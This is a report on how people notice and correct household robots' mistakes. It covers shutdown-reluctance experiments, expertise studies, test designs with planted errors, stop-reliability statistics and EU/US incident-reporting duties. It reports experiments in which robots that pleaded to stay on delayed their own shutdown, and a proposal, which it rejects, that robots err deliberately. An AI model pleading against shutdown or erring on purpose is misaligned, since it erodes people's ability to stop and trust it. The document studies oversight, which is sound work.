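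Neither experiment measured corrections. People may defer even more readily when a robot makes a mistake than when it makes a request, because letting a mistake pass takes no action. But these participants had known the robot for only minutes, and a family that has watched it misplace mugs for three months has much better grounds for overruling it. The results are most relevant to guests, new owners and anyone who assumes the robot must have a reason for what it is doing. A robot can weaken that assumption by saying how often it is wrong, for example "I get this wrong about one time in four."

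### Reluctance to switch a robot off

Stopping a machine that talks can feel rude, or even wrong. In *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!"* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a game with a small robot that had an expressive face, and then told them to switch it off. People took an average of 34.5 seconds when the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither.

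Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let 85 people choose whether to switch off a small humanoid robot after a session with it (*Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?*). The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on. Thirteen did, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent.

In both experiments, a robot's behaviour could delay its own shutdown, but the behaviour that made people hesitate differed. In the first, people took longer to switch off an agreeable robot. In the second, they hesitated longest when a robot that had been businesslike until then suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

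Nothing was going wrong in either room, so people lost nothing by waiting. A person whose child's hand is trapped in a cupboard is unlikely to pause to consider the robot's feelings. The results are more relevant to ordinary stops, which a household will need often, and to the decision to turn the robot off for the night or return it to the shop. Even a 12-second delay would give a robot time for three actions at the pace of Figure's dishwasher run.

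Makers can easily avoid the problem by having the robot answer "stop" with silence or a single word. It should never ask the person to reconsider, apologise at length or sound hurt, though it can still be charming at other times. The affection that people develop for a robot without encouragement is harder to address.

### What experience changes

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics or AI, and five experienced operators judged when a robot needed help. Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by placing a marker for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same difficulties at the same moments. The researchers then continued the simulation from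 each marker to measure how much ground the robot would have covered.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the middle group and the experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall, and often gave it no time to free itself. Experienced operators waited longer and pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while novices and the middle group often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In one tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

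The novices' early help did not lead the robot to explore significantly more ground than it did alone, whereas help from the other two groups made a clear difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone. Its only real mistake there came near the end of the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8, and the people in between at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 people answered this question. A robot that gave more weight to corrections from confident people would rely too much on novices in the first month.

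The comparison is weak partly because it had only five experienced operators, and its novices were staff and doctoral students at research institutions. The analysis also treats each person's four runs as though four different people had done them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A simulated tunnel also differs greatly from a kitchen, though in both it is hard to tell a robot that is stuck from one that is about to free itself.

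Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the Yale data, in which most people waited until the last moment. A robot stuck against a wall is obviously in trouble early on, but an arm moving smoothly towards the wrong hole looks fine until it arrives. New residents will probably interrupt a robot that pauses to compute its next movement and overlook one that moves smoothly to the wrong shelf. With practice, they should stop interrupting pauses sooner than they learn to notice wrong movements, because they will see the paused robot continue without help.

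Of the 27 people, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask so that they would not have to spot the problem themselves. People therefore seem willing to help, but their help does not always improve the situation. In the Q-OIL study, people who were used to remote control left the robot further from its goal in nearly a third of takeovers.

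### Attention, rarity and time

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching a radar-style display for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. The Yale participants instead missed more corrections in the first half of their 64 trials than in the second, presumably because they were still learning what to expect of the arm. But they had something to do every minute or so, and at least one trial in four included a failure.

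Household robots will fail less often as they improve, and rare faults are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments found a smaller effect when searchers could take back a hasty answer, as a person watching a slow robot sometimes can. If the Yale study's labels are indeed swapped, people in that study also missed more failures by the robot that failed less.

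A robot that improves could do more uncorrected damage if people watch it less closely. Suppose a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions and the resident misses 20% of them, correcting eight and letting two pass. An update then halves the mistakes to five, but the resident relaxes and misses 60%. Corrections fall from eight to two, which looks like progress in the maker's records, but uncorrected mistakes rise from two to three.

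Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable robot might occasionally make a deliberate, low-stakes mistake to reduce unnecessary corrections. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. This seems a bad idea in a home. Screeners are paid to look for weapons, and they find out afterwards which ones were fake. A resident who discovered that the robot put the butter in the oven on purpose would have good reason to distrust everything else it did. It would be better to tell people which steps are risky and let them ignore the rest.

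Much less is known about how often people correct a robot over weeks and months. Nobody appears to have published a count that follows the same people with the same household robot, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Repeat visitors to the hallway coffee robot paid it less attention. People who teach a robot by guiding its arm get better at it and find it less effort in later sessions, so practice may offset some of the boredom for those who keep going.

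People who start correcting a robot may not keep doing it. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or stopped using them why. They concluded that enjoyment and ease of use lead people to start using a robot, but that people keep using it only if it is useful. Those robots did no physical chores. An owner has more reason to be patient with a robot that washes the dishes, but may decide it isn't useful enough if it needs correcting every evening.

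### Evidence from homes

No public study has measured corrections by people living with a household robot that does chores. The makers may know more. 1X has had its own staff test NEO at home, and Figure ran trials in 30 real houses, but neither company has published how often the people present left a mistake uncorrected. Figure's results come from runs in which its staff, unlike residents, were watching for success or failure.

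Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech have announced the closest thing to a home study in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home*. They note that most tests of whether ordinary people can teach robots took place in laboratories with a robotics expert in the room. They plan to recruit people who care for older adults, both professionals and relatives, friends or neighbours, with no background in robotics or computer science. The participants will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks over three visits to the Aware Home, a house the university uses for research.

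On the first visit, participants will watch recordings of an expert breaking tasks into steps and teaching them. On the second, they will teach with automatic feedback, which includes comments from an AI model and a preview of the robot's movements in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose tasks of their own. A comparison group will skip the first visit. The paper, published in August 2026, describes this design but gives no results.

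Moorman and colleagues will compare how well participants think the robot performed with how well it did. This comparison bears directly on missed corrections, because a carer who overrates the robot after three visits will probably leave its mistakes uncorrected later. The study will show much less about attention, because participants come to the house to teach, and none of them will be trying to cook dinner or get a parent out of bed while the robot works.

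## Testing a correction channel before and after it enters a home

An assessor who checks only that the robot obeys "stop" is testing the part of a correction that the maker controls best. A correction keeps a wet mug off a laptop only if the resident notices the mistake, decides to intervene and acts in time, and the robot then understands the signal and complies.

### Multiplying the links

Multiplying the rates at which the links hold gives an estimate of how often a correction works. With illustrative rates,

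0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69

Nearly a third of mistakes go uncorrected, although no step fails in more than one in ten of the cases that reach it. Out of 100 mistakes, the resident notices 90, decides to act on 81 and acts in time on 73. The robot understands 69 of those signals and obeys nearly all of them.

| Link | Illustrative rate | Whole chain if this link never failed | What the assessor records |
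|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices | 90% | 76% | Whether the person can describe the mistake afterwards |
| The person decides to act | 90% | 76% | Whether those who noticed tried to correct it |
| The person acts in time | 90% | 76% | Whether the signal came early enough to prevent the damage |
| The robot understands | 95% | 72% | The robot's interpretation, from its log |
| The robot complies | 99% | 69% | The measured movement after the signal |

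Perfect compliance would add less than one percentage point, whereas halving the number of mistakes that people fail to notice would add almost four. But the step most likely to fail depends on the kind of mistake. Someone whose fingers are trapped by the robot will certainly notice and want to act, but they may be unable to reach a control, or the robot may not recognize the command or comply with it. The assessor should therefore calculate one chain for injuries and another for property damage, such as a wet laptop.

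*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, divides noticing a problem into two steps. A person first has to detect a cue, such as a laptop under the mug, and then interpret it as a sign of trouble. A badly designed display can hide the cue, while earlier beliefs about the robot and the effort of stepping in affect the interpretation. The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, so false alarms count as well as catches. A resident who shouts "stop" at every movement would catch every mistake but also keep the robot from clearing the table.

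### Planting errors while people do something else

An assessor can measure all five links by having the robot make mistakes on purpose.

1. Pick mistakes that would matter in a home and make them harmless, for instance by using a broken laptop and a mug with a little water in it.
2. Script the robot to make them at unannounced moments among many correct actions.
3. Give participants a job of their own, such as cooking a meal or booking a trip by phone.
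4. Record the room, the person's signals and the robot's log on one clock.
5. Ask afterwards what the robot did, before asking about any particular mistake.
6. Tell participants which mistakes were deliberate.

Violette and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, which are useful for the first step. A slip is a botched attempt at the right task, a lapse is a long stall, and a mistake is the smooth completion of the wrong task. The assessor should plant plenty of mistakes, because the robot is least likely to catch those itself.

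The script also needs correct actions that look wrong, because without them the test can't show how often people interrupt a robot that is doing well. In their hallway study, Stiber and colleagues found that some people mistook three intended behaviours of the coffee robot for errors, including gripping a cup tightly and taking two cups at once to keep the hot drink from burning anybody.

Planted errors should also be well spaced, because someone who has just seen one will watch more closely for the next. More than half of the hallway sessions with an error had several, so each participant's first planted error is the best guide to how people behave when they expect none.

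The interview separates people who did not notice an error from people who noticed and waited. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues asked participants for their reasons after each run, and one described giving the robot a set time to recover. On video, waiting looks the same as not noticing. The assessor must also keep people who noticed nothing in the results, because leaving them out would hide the missed corrections. Stiber and colleagues did exclude participants who reported no errors from their laboratory study, but that made sense because they wanted to know whether the robot could read people's reactions.

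A test of how quickly people stop a robot is better if it starts the clock when the mistake first becomes visible and reports the share of people who respond in time. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people said a stop command when a robot made a mistake. For errors in the first step of its task, they took 5.52 seconds on average when the robot had plain eyes, and 4.66 seconds when its eyes also showed what it was attending to. The clock started when the software launched the action, so these times include moments when nobody could have seen a mistake. With plain eyes, the times ranged from 2.45 to 12.73 seconds. If a mug would hit the floor after six seconds, the average would look safe even though many people would respond too late.

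### Why telling people to watch spoils the test

Participants told to watch a robot and correct its mistakes pay more attention than people do at home, because they know that errors are coming and have nothing else to do. Errors are also usually far more common in tests than in homes, and people miss rare faults more often, as the luggage searches showed. If people told to watch notice 90% of errors and people cooking dinner notice 40%, the chain works 69% of the time in the test and 30% in the kitchen.

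Nobody appears to have measured this gap with a household robot. An assessor could do so by telling half the participants to watch the robot and asking the other half to cook dinner.

The law gives another reason not to rely on someone watching the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires makers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, and one of the principles it lists for this is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot that is safe only while someone watches it closely would fit that principle badly.

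Realistic tests are slow. If one task in 20 contains a planted error and each task takes three minutes, an hour yields one error. Testing a hundred people for an hour each would yield 100 errors, enough to measure a rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. That is precise enough for the steps that depend on people, which fail often.

### Who takes part, and under what conditions

The test should include the people whose corrections are most likely to fail. Besides people with slurred speech, they include children, whose shouts speech recognition may miss, and wheelchair users, who may not be able to reach a button on a humanoid's chest. The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires assessors to consider children, older people and people with disabilities, but only for risks that more specific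 EU law does not cover.

Averages can hide failures in these groups. Suppose all 270 spoken stops by people with clear speech work, and 6 of 30 by people with slurred speech fail. The overall success rate is 98%, but one in five stops from the second group fails. The assessor should report each group's success rate separately.

Children need a different procedure, because toddlers' reactions shouldn't be tested beside a humanoid that might fall over. Recordings of children's voices, played from a child's height, can test whether the robot recognizes what they say and complies, but not whether a child would notice the robot's mistake.

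| Condition | Link most at risk | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Network down | Understanding | Unplug the router during a task, then try the voice and app controls |
| Music or a cooker hood on | Understanding | Speak from across the room at normal volume |
| Hands full | Acting in time | Have the participant carry a loaded tray |
| Back turned | Noticing | Plant a quiet mistake, such as the wrong object |
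| Remote operator connected | Compliance | Have a resident say "stop" while the operator steers |

Testing five groups under five conditions, with 300 trials of each combination, would take 7,500 trials. A more practical plan is to run all 300 trials per group in ordinary conditions and smaller tests on the combinations most likely to fail, such as slurred speech with music on.

ISO's 2024 draft of its service-robot standard has headings for verifying autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, but none for whether people correct the robot's mistakes. A certificate under the standard should therefore not be taken as evidence that they do.

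### How little a clean run proves

The human links fail often enough for a hundred errors to reveal the problem. A stop should almost never fail, and showing that takes many more trials. If a robot passes all of *n* independent trials, its failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

At that failure rate, a clean run of *n* trials would happen only 5% of the time.

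| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be | With five stops a day, one failure about every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2 days |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 days |

VITA-E's 30 successful voice stops belong in the first row.

Published figures may use a different convention. For a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20, *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2%, while the formula above gives 86.1%, because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end instead of 5%. A test report should state which convention it uses.

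The assessor also has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the results look good invalidates the calculation. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials if no stop fails and 473 if one does. Sequential tests do allow the assessor to end the trials early. According to *Physical AI*, one such test for comparing two policies needs up to 32% fewer trials.

Trials are rarely as independent as the formula assumes, since they may share a room, an operator or a microphone that is working well that day. Suppose ten people each say "stop" 30 times, and the correlation between one person's trials is 0.1. The 300 trials then give only about as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent ones, so even if none fails, the failure rate could be as high as 3.8%. Having 300 people say it once each would give much better evidence.

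Robotics researchers usually run fewer trials, typically 10 to 60 according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one team's protocol of 50 real-robot trials for each policy on each task and condition, run blind and with the policies in random order. This is a good way to compare two versions of a robot, but 50 stops without a failure would not show that a stop is reliable.

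A machine can do much of the repetitive testing. A loudspeaker playing one recorded stop command a minute, in many voices, would get through 3,000 in about two days. That is still too few to reliably detect a fault that appears once in a million stops, so an emergency stop also needs an engineering analysis of its circuit.

### Monitoring the robot in use

Once the robot is in a home, its log should record every stop, correction and takeover, along with the software version, the action interrupted and how far the robot moved afterwards. If the household agrees, the log should also record whether anyone was in the room.

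These logs contain only the mistakes that somebody corrected. To find the others, the maker can ask residents to check a random sample of uncorrected tasks from before-and-after photographs. Suppose a group of homes logs 1,000 uncorrected tasks and 60 corrections, of which 50 were necessary. The residents check 200 of the uncorrected tasks and find 16 wrong, or 8%. That suggests about 80 missed mistakes, so residents corrected 50 of about 130 mistakes, or 38%. With a sample of 200, the true rate of missed mistakes could easily be 5% or 13% instead of 8%. A resident may also overlook the same mistake twice, so somebody else in the household should check some of the photographs.

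The Machinery Regulation requires a narrower log. A machine must be able to keep records of "interventions" and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines whose behaviour evolves, makers must also keep data on the decisions of safety software for a year. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine, as it does elsewhere in the Regulation, so a resident's correction, such as "not on the laptop", might never enter the legal record. Both sets of data are required only to prove conformity when an authority asks.

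Every software update calls for new stop tests, even if it leaves the stop function unchanged. If an update raises the hand's speed from 0.5 to 0.7 metres a second, the hand would travel 129 centimetres after a spoken stop instead of 90, according to the earlier formula for stopping distance. The robot would recognise and carry out the command exactly as before, but people would stop it in time less often. Tests with participants need repeating when an update changes what people see or hear, or how often the robot fails.

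Measuring how far a robot's hand travels before it stops reveals a decline in performance sooner than counting failed stops. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when the researchers scored only success or failure, and 18 when they used a graded score. The saving will differ for stops, but an extra 10 centimetres of travel each time is a warning even if every stop still counts as a success.

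A small comparison that records only success or failure gives weak evidence of which policy is better. In one comparison in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% chance that the second was better.

### When the maker has to report an incident

In the EU, the clearest duty to report accidents comes from Article 20 of the general product safety law. A manufacturer must notify the authorities "without undue delay" once it knows that its product has caused an accident that killed someone or seriously affected their health, even temporarily. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a responsible person inside the EU must make sure the report goes in.

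The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025), which explain the online reporting portal, confirm that this duty covers all products, including those that more specific EU laws regulate. The duty therefore applies to a humanoid whether it counts as machinery or as a household appliance.

The Machinery Regulation goes further for robots that count as machinery. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its machine does not comply with the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk to people or, where appropriate, to animals or property, the manufacturer must inform the authorities immediately, even if no one has been hurt.

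According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), companies must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If they are unsure whether the information is reportable, they may normally take up to 10 working days to investigate. A company must report even if nobody has been injured. The statute, as published by govinfo, covers a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard", which is broad enough to include a stop function that sometimes fails.

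| Event | EU accident duty | EU Machinery Regulation | US duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks a resident's wrist | Report | Report if the robot breaks the rules | Report if a defect or unreasonable risk may be responsible |
| The robot ignores "stop" and nobody is hurt | No report | Report if the robot breaks the rules and poses a risk | Report if the defect could cause a substantial risk of injury |
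| The robot ruins a laptop | No report | Possibly, as a risk to property | Probably no report |

The last entry reflects the CPSC's view of its job. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Feldman, as the agency's acting chairman, told toymakers worried about AI that its mission "has always meant physical injury".

These duties still apply when a robot learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve, learning must not change settings in a way that could create a hazard, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. A European Union regulation of July 2026 will add the monitoring and serious-incident rules of the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These rules will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk, either as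 a safety component or as the product itself, so it is still uncertain how far they will apply to household robots.

The CPSC's reporting guidance does not mention products that learn. In 2021, CPSC staff proposed a way to evaluate them in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, but the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted the document when it was published.

Both systems leave a practical gap, because the company's duties start when it learns of the problem. If a robot picks up a dangerous habit in one home and sends no logs to its maker, the maker may never find out. A button that lets the resident report an incident and choose which recordings to attach would help without sending the maker everything.

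The robot may also have changed by the time anyone investigates, so after an accident it should stop learning and save a copy of its software, its stored household rules and its recent log. An EU accident report has to include the product's type and identification number, but two robots with the same type number may have learned different things.
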